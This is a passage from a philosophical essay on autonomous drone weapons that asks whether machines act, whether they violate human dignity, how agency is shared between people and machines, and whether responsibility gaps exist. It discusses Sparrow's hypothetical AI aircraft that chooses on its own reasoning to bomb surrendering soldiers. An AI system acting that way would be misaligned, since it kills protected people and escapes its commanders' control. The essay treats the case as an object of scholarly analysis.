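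A person can become an object without anything else becoming a subject. Bathroom scales measure whoever stands on them without being a subject, and a drone can detect a person in the same way. Virilio's slogan, by contrast, suggests that machines become subjects as we become objects. Bishop writes that in Virilio's work the object can take over the subject's role and so dispose of us, but he also recalls many technology critics' argument that human agency has only moved to the programming stage. That argument fits the Zaporizhzhia drone better, since people chose what it would look for.

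Autonomy does change the situation of the person below, though. Sartre wrote in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that soldiers crawling through the brush on a raid can feel watched by a farmhouse on a hill, because there may be someone at the window. If the house turns out to be empty, they were wrong to feel watched. Soldiers under an autonomous drone are right to be afraid, even though nobody is watching them. Dorrian (2014), in *Drone Semiosis*, noted that a drone has no cockpit and no face, and described it as "a striking image of non-reciprocality", but he was writing about drones that people operated from a distance. The pilot of such a drone can still see a man below drop his rifle and raise his hands, even though the man cannot see the pilot.

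### Whether only something with experience can act

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma comes close to saying that a drone cannot act because it lacks experience. He starts with the idea that an agent is something that performs acts. A dog does this, but a tree growing leaves does not. A moral agent must also be accountable for what it does, which Himma thinks requires choosing its acts freely and knowing right from wrong.

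To know right from wrong, a moral agent needs concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". She must grasp basic principles, such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. She must also notice the facts that make a principle relevant and apply it correctly in clear cases, such as recognizing that setting fire to someone is forbidden. Himma argues that all of this presupposes consciousness, so for him, whether a machine could be a moral agent depends on whether it could be conscious.

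Himma's most direct reason concerns accountability. He writes that it seems irrational to praise or censure something that is not conscious, because praise and censure make sense only for a being that can feel pride or shame. This may well be right, but something can act even if it makes no sense to blame it. Himma himself thinks that dogs act without being moral agents. To conclude that a drone cannot act, one has to add that action requires beliefs, desires or intentions, and that only a conscious being can have them.

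Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that beliefs, desires and intentions do not require consciousness. Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to take her passport to Zurich, but having the belief does not feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and wanting it need not feel like anything either. Semler responds to theories that define desire in terms of pleasure by arguing that if getting what we want causes the pleasure, then the pleasure is separate from the wanting. Intentions, in Semler's view, are more like plans than feelings.

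These examples all involve people who are conscious anyway. Searle thought that an unconscious belief counts as a belief only because it could become conscious, which would mean that a being with no experience has no beliefs. Semler can answer that Kaitlyn's belief is a belief because of its function, and that a being that worked exactly like her but had no experience would have a state with the same function. This is plausible, but it assumes that any state with that function is a belief, which Searle rejected.

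On the standard account, the drone does not act, whether or not action requires experience. Its label does not function as a belief, because the drone has nothing to combine it with in reasoning. Even if engineers could give the drone a faint sensation of warmth, that would not change.

Companies and states are a different kind of counterexample to the claim that only an experiencing subject can act. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and hardly anybody thinks Russia itself is conscious. Semler cites Christian List and Philip Pettit among the philosophers who think companies can be moral agents without being conscious.

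List and Pettit argue that groups can have judgements of their own, whereas a sceptic will say that "Russia invaded" is only shorthand for what many Russians did. In an invented case that illustrates List and Pettit's argument, an army requires a board of three officers to approve each strike, and the board may approve one only if the target is military and no civilians are nearby.

| Officer | Is the target military? | Is the area free of civilians? | Should we strike? |
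|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The officers reject the strike by two to one if they vote on it directly, but if they vote on the two questions and then apply the rule, the board approves a strike that most of its members oppose. To make its decisions fit its stated reasons, a board has to use something like the second procedure. Its judgement will then sometimes differ from that of most members, so "the board judged that the strike was permissible" cannot simply be shorthand for what most of them judged.

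The usual reply is that these groups consist of people. Without officers who read the reports, argue about them and vote, the board would decide nothing. The reply is fair, so companies and boards do not prove that something could act with no consciousness anywhere in it. Semler mentions the reply and does not base the case on companies.

But the reply also weakens the original claim, which was that an agent must itself have experiences. Now it is enough that some of its parts do. An army with drones meets that requirement, so it could attack by means of a drone, just as an insurance company cancels a policy when its computer sends the letter. The drone would then be part of how the army acts, but no more an agent in its own right than the insurer's computer.

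If a company closes a factory, we can ask for its reasons, and somebody can state them, defend them or persuade the board to change its mind. The company does not need feelings of its own for this. A drone can do none of it, and this seems a better explanation than its lack of experience for why it does not act as companies do.

### The person under attack

Whether or not the drone is a subject, the person it kills certainly is. Many opponents of autonomous weapons therefore argue from what we owe to the victim:

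1. Killing a person permissibly requires recognising him as a person.
2. A machine cannot recognise anyone as a person.
3. So a machine may not decide to kill.

Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names the philosopher Peter Asaro and the lawyer Christof Heyns among those who have argued that such weapons are against human dignity. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes both, and their arguments differ. Asaro wants a prohibition to preserve "human morality, dignity, justice, and law", so he is concerned with what delegating the decision does to morality and law as well as with the victim. Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, claims that using unmanned systems to deliver force "violates the right to dignity of those against whom the force is used".

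Heyns made that claim about law enforcement, where the first premise is much easier to accept, so the argument may not work for armies. A police officer may normally shoot a man only to stop him from killing or gravely injuring someone, so she has to attend to what this particular man is doing, whereas a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) notes that combatants are legally liable to be killed at any time, so a right to life in war can only be a right not to be killed arbitrarily, unaccountably or otherwise inhumanely.

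Sparrow offers a version for war. In an essay on the morality of warfare, Nagel wrote that whatever we do to another person intentionally "must be aimed at him as a subject". It should express an attitude to him and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise it and see that he is its object. Sparrow takes this to explain why soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians, because asking whether someone might have a right not to be attacked already acknowledges that he is a person. Sparrow thinks this relation between persons is missing when an autonomous weapon launches an attack.

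The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* puts a similar thought in Kant's terms. If it is wrong to treat persons as mere means, it also seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. The essay adds that people can feel mercy, and so can choose not to kill even when killing is permitted.

In an essay on the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell gives a clear example of recognising an enemy as a person. He had gone out to snipe at Fascists, and a man ran along the top of the trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because the trousers made the man look like a fellow creature rather than a Fascist. If he had fired without noticing them, he would have done what soldiers ordinarily do, and few people would call it murder. Recognition in this full sense usually makes killing harder, so it is difficult to make it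 a condition of permissible killing.

Defenders of the first premise can mean something weaker, perhaps only that somebody has to judge that the people under attack are combatants. The table shows how much various users know about their victims, and what the weapon does to tell people apart from other things.

| Weapon | Does the user know who is there? | Could someone who arrives later be the victim? | Does the weapon pick out people? |
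|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Yes, she sees him | No | No |
| Artillery on a trench | Only that soldiers are there | Yes, for a minute or so | No |
| Bomb from high altitude, or a cruise missile | Often not | Yes, until it lands | No |
| Landmine | No | Yes, for years | No |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | No | Yes | Apparently not, it picked out objects |
| Bakhmut drones, as reported | No | Yes | Yes, along with whatever else they detected |

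Sparrow himself considers several of these cases. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away probably doesn't know whom she is about to kill. When someone lays a mine, it is not yet determined whom it will kill. Sparrow admits that if these people can stand in a relation of respect to their victims, it is unclear why someone who launches an autonomous weapon could not.

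Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, turns difficulties like this into a general challenge. Opponents of these weapons have yet to agree on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. Ignorance of the victim doesn't qualify, because artillery crews are ignorant too. The fact that nobody has chosen the victim doesn't qualify either, because that is also true of mines. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, proposes that the real issue is violence by something that is not conscious against something that is. This captures what is eerie about the drone, but it applies equally to a landmine.

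The last column of the table looks more promising, since the Bakhmut drones detected people and attacked them on that basis. But if picking people out offends against their dignity, a drone that searches only for propane tanks does not offend, even when it kills three people against a wall. And if detection alone were the offense, a drone that detected people in order to steer away from them would offend too. The objection would have to be that the weapon picks people out *in order to kill them*. It is hard to see why that is a greater insult than being blown up by a shell that doesn't distinguish people from mud.

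Critics also doubt that arguments should rely so heavily on dignity. Sharkey counts the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher among them. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls human dignity an essentially open concept, which has been useful in international politics since 1948 because it lets even the fiercest adversaries express agreement. A concept that is useful for that reason is unlikely to settle a dispute between them. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, argues that merely asserting that autonomous weapons threaten dignity begs the question.

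Some defenders of autonomous weapons, Sparrow reports, argue that a person killed by a missile dies in the same way whether it came from a robot, a piloted drone or a crewed helicopter. Ethik und Militär's *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* even suggests that a weapon that killed at once might violate dignity less than imprecise weapons, which have left many people to die slowly and without medical care.

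Opponents of the weapons have several answers. One is to accept the comparison and its consequences. Sparrow remarks that many people are already uneasy about mines and anonymous killing from a distance, and that comparing autonomous weapons with these might only increase their unease. This answer is consistent, but opponents who give it must drop the claim that autonomy introduces a new wrong, and must be ready to condemn a good deal of ordinary artillery.

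Another answer is that human beings should make the decision to kill on principle, whatever the results. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends this argument over the more common one that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Engineers might one day solve that problem, and the common argument also implies that using such weapons against soldiers is acceptable as long as no civilians are harmed. These are good reasons for wanting an argument from dignity, but they do not show that its first premise is true.

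Sparrow's own answer relies on convention. Standards for the respectful treatment of prisoners and corpses vary between societies, but that doesn't mean a soldier may mutilate corpses because he sees no harm in it. In a society that regards mutilation as desecration, mutilating a dead enemy expresses contempt for him, even though he cannot suffer. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and he thinks the best explanation is that people feel it treats the enemy like vermin. He replies to the missile objection that an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon is killing with the whole machine rather than launching a missile, and that killing by this means expresses the contempt.

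Sparrow concedes that resting the case on convention makes it much weaker than critics would like, though he believes it can still justify a treaty. This matters because conventions change. If armies use autonomous drones for twenty years, people may come to see them as they now see artillery, and on this view the drones would become less disrespectful as the shock faded. Sparrow can reply that the duty to respect an enemy is much less open to revision than the customs that express it. That is probably true, but the duty alone does not determine which weapons are disrespectful.

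The 2016 reply to Sparrow argues that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, using them would be consistent with respect, at least where it would be permissible to send soldiers. Sparrow had already resisted this reasoning. He argued that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow would not be much swayed even if the civilians themselves preferred the machines, since somebody has in effect told them to choose between autonomous weapons and badly trained nineteen-year-olds with guns. He seems right that such a choice is not real consent. But an army that must fight in a town still has to choose how to do it, and choosing the way that kills more of the inhabitants hardly seems to respect them.

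The second premise, that machines cannot recognise persons, is true of every drone described so far. Software with a category called "person" only detects a shape. It is less certain that no machine could ever recognise persons. Semler argues that something without experience could still know a great deal about pain, including that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad. Semler also argues that this knowledge is enough to have the concept of pain and act on it. Someone who accepts this could reject the drones in Ukraine for failing to recognise persons, but have no objection in principle to a much better machine.

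In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Elke Schwarz (2026) bases her argument on the relation between people rather than on what machines can do. In her view, using force responsibly means considering everyone it affects as a human being, not as an abstract recipient of violence or a data point. This is compatible with representing people as numbers. A heart monitor turns a patient into numbers as thoroughly as a drone's camera does, and nobody finds it degrading, because a nurse will come if the numbers change. But no one will come to help a soldier whom a quadcopter in "Terminator mode" has turned into a rectangle with a score beside it.

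This can matter a great deal to the soldier. Armies may not attack people who have surrendered or are too injured to fight, and Sparrow points out how hard it would be for a computer to tell an unconscious, badly wounded man from one lying in ambush. A person might get this wrong too, but she knows there is a difference. Software that attacks anything it labels "person" does not distinguish between the two, and the wounded man cannot make it do so. So the dignity argument does identify a duty that a user owes the people she attacks, which is not to send out a weapon that will keep attacking them once they are no longer fair targets. Artillery crews and minelayers have the same duty, and minelayers have a very poor record of meeting it.

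## Agency shared between people and machines

Some sociologists and feminist theorists hold that people and machines act together and that neither acts alone, a view known as *distributed agency*. They think it is a mistake to separate the drone from the people who use it and then ask which of them acts, as the arguments so far have done. On this view, "the drone killed three people" and "the Russians killed three people" are wrong in the same way, because each names only part of what acted.

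### The gun and the gunman

The French sociologist Bruno Latour makes the best-known argument for this view in *Pandora's Hope* (Latour, 1999). He begins with two American slogans. Campaigners for gun control say that guns kill people, which suggests that a gun can turn a law-abiding citizen into a dangerous one. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people, which suggests that a gun is a neutral tool that only helps its owner do faster what he would have done anyway.

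Latour imagines an angry man who wants revenge but isn't strong enough to take it, so he picks up a gun. If he does what he had planned, the gun is only a tool. But Latour thinks the man and the gun usually acquire a goal together that neither had before. The man wanted only to injure someone, but now that he is holding a gun he wants to kill. Latour concludes that the actor is "someone else", a citizen-gun, rather than the man or the gun alone. He calls anything that takes part in an action, human or not, an *actant*.

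The Bakhmut test, if it happened as reported, illustrates how a machine can change what its users are trying to do. A pilot with a video feed can set out to kill a particular soldier she sees, but the users at Bakhmut could only set out to kill whoever turned up.

It doesn't follow that the users and the machine share the new goal. If holding a gun makes a man want to kill, the desire is his. The gun has changed too, from being in a drawer to being in a hand, but it hasn't gained a desire. Latour deliberately treats the two changes alike. In *On Technical Mediation* (Latour, 1994), an earlier version of the argument, he was looking for ways to escape the dualism of humans and non-humans, so he doesn't start by sorting things into subjects and objects. That may be a good way to notice what machines change, but it can't show that a gun and a gunman want things in the same sense.

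Latour also argues that an action belongs to everything that made it possible. In his example, a chimpanzee needs a sharpened stick to reach a banana, so the chimpanzee and the stick reach it together. "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies," he writes, and he counts airports and launch pads as part of what flies. He concludes that purposeful action is a property of institutions, not of objects or human beings. He is right that people depend on tools and institutions more than they notice, and that a gunner with no army is no longer a soldier. But an action can depend on things that don't perform it, as swimming depends on water.

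Latour's idea of *delegation* is more helpful for understanding the drone. In his example, a university wants drivers to slow down on campus. Instead of posting a policeman, its engineers lay a speed bump, which the French call a sleeping policeman. The bump still slows cars after the engineers have left. It also changes the drivers' reason for slowing down, from protecting students to protecting their own suspension.

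An autonomous drone replaces a pilot in much the same way. The people in Zaporizhzhia who put plastic sheeting around propane tanks are responding to absent programmers, who chose in advance what the network would learn to recognise.

### Agency as something that happens between things

Latour starts with a man and a gun as separate things and then joins them. Karen Barad, a feminist theorist and former professor of theoretical physics, holds that individuals do not exist before their interactions. Suchman (2016), in *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary*, quotes Barad's claim that "agency is not an attribute, but the ongoing reconfiguring of the world". If so, it is a mistake to ask how much agency a drone has, because agency arises in the interactions that make the drone and the people involved what they are.

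Barad illustrates this with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. Someone is feeling her way across a dark room with a stick. If she grips it firmly, she feels the floor at its tip, and the stick is part of what does the sensing, but if she holds it loosely, she feels the stick itself as an object. The line between the person sensing and what she senses therefore depends on how she uses the stick. Barad calls drawing such a line a *cut*, and thinks every boundary between a person and a thing comes about in a similar way.

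Suchman and Weber (2016) apply these ideas to weapons in *Human–machine autonomies*, with the declared aim of strengthening the case against automating them. Most opponents of autonomous weapons argue that machines lack some ability that soldiers have. Suchman and Weber instead trace the idea of an autonomous machine back through robotics to early cybernetics, and they treat the automation of weapons as the result of what particular people keep doing, which others could still interrupt. In the introduction to their essay, which the blog post *Crossing the line* presents, they treat autonomy as an effect of such practices. People are responsible within particular arrangements of humans and machines, not from outside them.

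Because agency is shared, Suchman and Weber ask whether the whole arrangement of people and machines leaves anyone able to deliberate before a weapon fires. They object to autonomous weapons on the grounds that these leave no one able to do so. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing for a United Nations meeting, Suchman (2016) defines autonomy as self-directed action "whether by humans, machines or complex human-machine systems" and makes awareness of the situation a condition of acting lawfully.

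A test that covers whole systems is useful because a team can notice what none of its members would notice alone. A sniper with poor eyesight may be safe to deploy beside a good spotter. According to published accounts of Zaporizhzhia, the users could not see the people sheltering under the apartment wall, and nothing suggests that the software checked for them. The system as a whole did not detect them, which is a more serious criticism than saying that the drone alone did not.

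### One strike and its contributors

Everybody accepts that a strike has many causes, but distributed agency has to be a stronger claim than that, as an example shows. Suppose a drone dives at a propane tank behind a shop and the explosion kills a man. The details are invented, but the work is divided roughly as it seems to be for the drones in Ukraine.

| Contributor | Contribution | How it could have gone differently |
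|---|---|---|
| Labellers | Drew rectangles around tanks in thousands of pictures | Other labels would have taught the network another standard |
| Programmers | Put "propane tank" on the target list, set the threshold and connected the label to the steering | They could have used the same label to count stock |
| Commander | Chose the gas station and the evening | The drone could have gone elsewhere or stayed on the ground |
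| Launch crew | Loaded pictures of the terrain and released the drone | They could have refused |
| Camera | Recorded the scene in evening light | Glare could have hidden the tank |
| Classifier | Gave the left tank 0.83 and the right tank 0.64 | With the scores reversed, the man might have lived |

Davidson could accept every row of the table. He would say that the people in it acted, even if the labellers did not know they were helping to kill anyone, and that the camera and the classifier are like a bat that drives a ball through a window. Nyholm also keeps people and machines distinct, though he describes people as collaborating with the machines they supervise.

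Latour would say that the table leaves out how the contributors changed one another. Perhaps the commander first wanted to cut the enemy's fuel supply, but a fuel supply has no shape that a camera can record, so the aim narrowed to propane tanks, which a network could learn to recognise. The programmers may only have wanted a classifier that worked. Together they would have adopted a policy of blowing up propane tanks in a city, which neither had set out to do. This is a guess about Zaporizhzhia, because nobody has published evidence of how the users there chose their targets. Documents or interviews could settle the question, but an investigator who only listed contributions to the finished plan would not think to ask it.

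Barad disputes the way the table is divided into rows. It lists the labellers and the classifier separately, although the classifier's standard consists largely of the labellers' judgements in another form. Someone else could merge the two rows, or add one for the company that sold the computer. This is a fair warning against treating the list as complete, but some of the divisions are hard to dismiss as just one way of drawing the lines among others. An army can send up the same drone with a new crew, or give the same crew a retrained network, and see which change affects the result. Barad can rightly answer that this experiment draws a boundary too, but that boundary lets the army predict what the next drone will hit.

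The remaining claim is that the whole arrangement killed the man. A board of officers can act as a group because it can weigh reasons and change its mind. If the army behind this strike can do the same, then the army killed him, and there is no need to add that the camera did too. If it can't, saying that the whole arrangement acted seems to mean only that all of its parts were needed, which the table already shows.

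### A person who can refuse to fire

Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, thinks we should insist on the difference between people and machines. In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), he makes what he calls the argument from human agency. A soldier who is entitled to shoot an enemy can still decide not to, perhaps because she pities him or has had enough of killing. Once someone has programmed and launched an autonomous weapon, it will attack whatever meets its conditions, and no one can decide to spare a particular person. Leveringhaus considers this a reason not to use such weapons, even if they would follow the laws of war perfectly.

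The users of an autonomous drone can refuse to launch it, but they make that decision about a place, such as a gas station or a stretch of front, before anyone knows who will be there. Orwell spared a man because the man was holding up his trousers, and nobody could have listed that reason beforehand.

The value of being able to refuse is also open to doubt. A soldier who is free to spare an enemy she is permitted to kill is also free to shoot a prisoner, and armies work hard to limit that freedom. Leveringhaus needs the chance of mercy to matter even when a machine would wrongly kill fewer people than a soldier would. This may be defensible as a claim about what killing should involve, but it is less convincing as a claim about what is best for the people on the ground.

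Theorists of distributed agency object instead to Leveringhaus's assumption that there is a purely human agency to preserve. Even when a pilot flies the drone, she sees what its sensors record, and software may already have marked somebody as suspicious. She then has to interpret that classification, with advice from analysts, lawyers and senior officers. If she fires, it is hard to find any part of her decision that owed nothing to the equipment or the other people. They conclude that the isolated human agent Leveringhaus defends does not exist in drone warfare.

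This is a good description of how such decisions happen, but it doesn't refute the argument. The pilot's decision may depend on many other people and machines, but she can still decide not to fire, which no one could do at Zaporizhzhia. Similarly, a trial with a jury differs from one without, even though the jurors' verdict depends on what the lawyers and witnesses choose to show them.

Still, the objection improves the argument. A soldier's ability to refuse depends partly on other people, who decide whether she has enough time, a usable picture of the situation and a commander who will tolerate a refusal. An army could keep a person in every loop but give her only two seconds to object, which would remove Leveringhaus's reason for wanting her there.

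### Distributed agency as advice to armies

In her policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, defines human agency as the capacity to decide and act. She finds that American and British military thinking assigns people and machines the tasks each does best. This approach assumes that their strengths stay the same when they work together.

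Bode argues that people are poor at staying alert while a machine does the work, so automating a task can create a weakness that the planners did not account for. Bode also cites evidence of *automation bias*, operators' tendency to defer to the machine, and notes that the crews of some air defence systems may have only seconds to authorise fire. In such cases, the person in the loop may be there mainly for reassurance.

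Bode therefore places ways of working with machines on a spectrum from human agency to machine agency. She asks armies to map where their own practices fall and which way they are moving, decide where leaning towards machine agency is acceptable, and write guidelines accordingly. Leaning that way may do little harm when software sorts data, but a great deal when it nominates targets.

Bode's line is somewhat awkward because, on this theory, nobody can separate its two ends, human and machine agency. She recognises the difficulty, calling the idea of machine agency apart from human processes problematic because programmers' choices and people's labels go into every such system. Her line makes more sense as a measure of how much room people have to use their judgement.

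Even so, the Zaporizhzhia drone is hard to place. During the flight it belongs at the machine end, but before launch people did nearly everything. Bode warns against looking only at the last moments of a decision, so an army following her advice would do better to map each stage separately. Some stages may be hard to map. In an earlier book, Bode and Huelss expected autonomous weapons to bring a "drastically distributed agency", with decisive parts probably inaccessible to human reasoning.

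### Where to draw the line, and who answers for it

A commander on trial might use the idea of shared agency in her defense, saying that she was one contributor among many and that the classifier picked the tank. Latour seems to support her, because he writes that the various actants must share responsibility for an action. But if part of the responsibility for a death falls on a classifier, nobody will answer for that part.

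Defenders of distributed agency reply that we already let people escape blame by drawing the line in a convenient place. Suppose a drone destroys the wrong shed. If the army reports a software error, it draws the line around the drone and leaves out the people who set the threshold. If it reports an operator error, it draws the line around one soldier. Bode calls someone in that soldier's position a *moral crumple zone*, a term borrowed from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, an operator with little real control can absorb the blame and protect the system and those who built it.

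Suchman and Weber open their chapter with Barad's claim that we are responsible for the world because we help shape the practices that produce it. By this reasoning, whoever decides what counts as "the machine" and what counts as "the operator" in the shed has made a choice and can be asked to defend it. The commander makes such a choice in her plea when she attributes the selection of the tank to the classifier and leaves out her own order to use it.

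This is a good answer to the commander, but it assumes that people can make choices and defend them. If individuals are only effects of their relations, as Barad says, it isn't obvious who can answer for a choice. Suchman offers a solution that Latour's symmetry does not allow. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), she accepts that people and machines shape each other but denies that they do so equally, because people put such arrangements together. A person shaped by her upbringing can still answer for what she does, and the same seems true of a commander shaped by her equipment. If, as the title of Suchman and Thimm (2024) puts it, *There is no such thing as a machine that acts outside of relations with humans*, then "the drone did it" can never be a complete explanation.

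It remains difficult to say who shares in an autonomous weapon's actions. Suchman's chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) proposes to extend the question of human control from military operations to democratic governance, which would bring in governments and perhaps voters. In SGR's *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, she points out that a technology becomes harder to undo as it gains money, political support and infrastructure, so the people who could stop it most easily are often those who acted earliest. But a court can't use an account that includes every taxpayer. To narrow it, we have to ask which particular people knew what the weapon might do and which could have prevented it.

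The dispute affects the popular demand that weapons remain under "meaningful human control", which critics attack from opposite sides. Hälterlein and Weber, in *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, think the demand rests on a mistaken assumption that people can keep their autonomy intact while using such machines. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a strong version of the demand is stricter than necessary, because armies can set limits on area and target before launch and so keep clear lines of responsibility for a weapon that nobody supervises in flight.

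Both sides draw attention to what people do before the drone takes off, but Wood's proposal is easier to apply to a particular death. At Zaporizhzhia the known limits were a gas station and certain kinds of object. Whoever set them could have seen on a map that an apartment building was on the way.

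## Whether responsibility depends on the drone having acted

The users of the Zaporizhzhia drone could have found the apartment building on a map, but they could not have known that the drone would hit its wall, or who would be sheltering below. Some philosophers think such ignorance can leave nobody responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. They call this a *responsibility gap*, meaning a harm of the kind someone would normally answer for, but for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Their arguments often assume that the machine itself acted, so if drones do not act, the gap may disappear.

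A responsibility gap is easy to confuse with two more ordinary problems, finding the people responsible and working out each person's share. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives an example of each. If you step in chewing gum, you will probably never find out who dropped it, but somebody did. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died, and it was hard to divide the responsibility among the crewman who slept while the doors stood open, whoever should have checked them, and the ship's designers. In both cases, people were responsible. Outsiders may never learn who launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia, but that would not make those people any less responsible.

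### Machines that their makers cannot predict

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is about learning machines rather than weapons. He argued that responsibility for an ordinary machine passes from the maker to the operator. The maker of a lawnmower explains in the manual what the mower will do, and anyone who then uses it takes over responsibility for the results. If the mower does something the manual rules out, the maker is responsible again.

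Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagined a robot pet that keeps learning in its owner's home. It learns to move faster by galloping, and soon afterwards runs into a small child and injures her. Neither the maker nor the owner had programmed or taught it to gallop.

Matthias thought we may hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires her to know how it will behave. Nobody can tell what a trained network will do by inspecting it, so the more makers rely on learning, the more control they give up, and nobody else gains it. He concluded that we must either do without such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

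The Zaporizhzhia drone is a weaker case than the robot pet, because nothing in the reports suggests that its software kept learning in flight. Miller (2025) points out that a weapon may be fairly predictable if its makers prevent it from updating itself during a mission. The drone's developers could have tested the finished network on new pictures and flown the drone among tall buildings. Like anyone who fires a rocket, they could not have known what it would meet on one particular evening.

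People also answer for many things they can no longer control. Suppose a man with epilepsy knows that he might have a seizure at the wheel but drives anyway, has one, and injures a cyclist. He could not steer during the seizure, yet most of us would hold him responsible for her injuries. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses this case to argue that responsibility does not require control over what follows. It is enough that the driver helped to cause the accident, was able to weigh the risk and decide, and knew or should have known what might happen.

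To be responsible, the driver only had to foresee the kind of harm, not which cyclist he would hit or where. The chapter allows that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm. That might be true of a galloping toy, but it is hard to believe of an explosive drone flying in a city.

Armies also use such weapons many times. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each drone has a 1% chance of missing its target and hitting a home. The user of a single drone can reasonably expect to miss the houses. But if an army launches 200 of them, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one home is hit is

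1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. Nobody can predict which drone will do it, but whoever orders the campaign can be fairly sure that one of them will.

### Sparrow's argument by elimination

Robert Sparrow applied the idea of a responsibility gap to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, flown by advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers. It has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, we would call it a war crime and know whom to charge.

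Sparrow considers each candidate in turn:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for them, because they can neither predict nor control what the machine chooses.
3. The commander cannot, because his orders do not determine what it attacks.
4. The machine cannot, because nothing we did to it would punish it.
5. So nobody can, and it would be wrong to use the weapon.

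He bases the requirement that someone answer for a killing on respect for the enemy. If we kill people, we owe it to them to value their lives enough that somebody accepts responsibility for ending them.

The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong people, in which case the army took that risk when it bought the weapon. Sparrow thinks that if the machine really makes its own choices, blaming the programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

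Armies would prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when artillery shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that miss their targets, but he thinks it becomes less fair as machines choose more for themselves, since the commander would then answer for decisions he did not make.

The machine is the remaining candidate. Sparrow assumes that holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and he doubts that a machine could suffer in the way punishment requires. (Whether people's wish to punish someone creates a further problem is a separate matter.)

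### Where the argument needs an agent

The premises about the programmers and the commander seem to rest on unpredictability. Nyholm shows that unpredictability is not enough to support them. Someone who chooses to use a device that she knows is dangerous and that works by a randomising algorithm can be responsible for the harm it does, even though she can neither predict nor control it. For example, if she sets up a gun in a market square and lets the algorithm determine where it points, she is not excused by having no idea whom it will hit.

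So to be excused, the commander must be able to say that the machine *chose* what to attack, as a soldier does when he shoots a prisoner against orders. It isn't enough that the commander could not have known what it would attack. The aircraft in Sparrow's example resembles that soldier because Sparrow describes it as having reasons of its own.

The drones in Ukraine have no such reasons. On the standard account they do not act, and even on Nyholm's more generous account they have only simple kinds of agency. If that is right, the users at Zaporizhzhia are in the position of the woman with the gun, and they cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to a choice the drone made.

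Sparrow's argument also requires a machine that is independent enough to excuse its commander but cannot be held responsible for what it does. This is a difficulty because, if the machine understands enough to take over the commander's responsibility, it is not obvious why it cannot bear that responsibility itself. Sparrow's precedent is child soldiers, who make decisions that their officers cannot fully control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. He thinks an autonomous weapon could be in the same position.

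*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses a similar case to reach the opposite conclusion. An officer arms a child to fight the enemy, and the child kills civilians. Few people would hold the child responsible, but most would hold the officer responsible, because he knew that something like this might happen and that he could not prevent it once the child was fighting.

Sparrow could reply that the officer is responsible for arming the child but not for the child's choice of victims. That distinction would matter if the child had done something unrelated to the task, such as burning down his own village to settle a family quarrel. But killing the wrong people is the most obvious danger of giving a child a gun and sending him to kill. So if an autonomous weapon really were like a child soldier, we should expect its commander to bear more responsibility than if he had sent an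 adult.

Sparrow seems to think that the Zaporizhzhia drone was nothing like the aircraft he imagined in 2007. He told Jacobin in September 2026 that there was "not an enormous amount of choice going on there". He compared it with an American anti-ship missile that can pick out the most valuable ship in a group, or the next most valuable if another missile has already destroyed the first. He still wants people to stop armies from handing more and more targeting decisions to machines. But his argument for a responsibility gap applies only where the machine makes the choice, so by his own description it does little to relieve this drone's users of responsibility.

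The users have even less of an excuse because the three people died when the drone failed to clear a building and hit a wall, as a rocket might have done. Even if the drone had chosen one propane tank over another as freely as a person could, it did not choose to hit the wall. No theory about who selected the tank explains why the users should not answer for the crash.

### Partners or instruments

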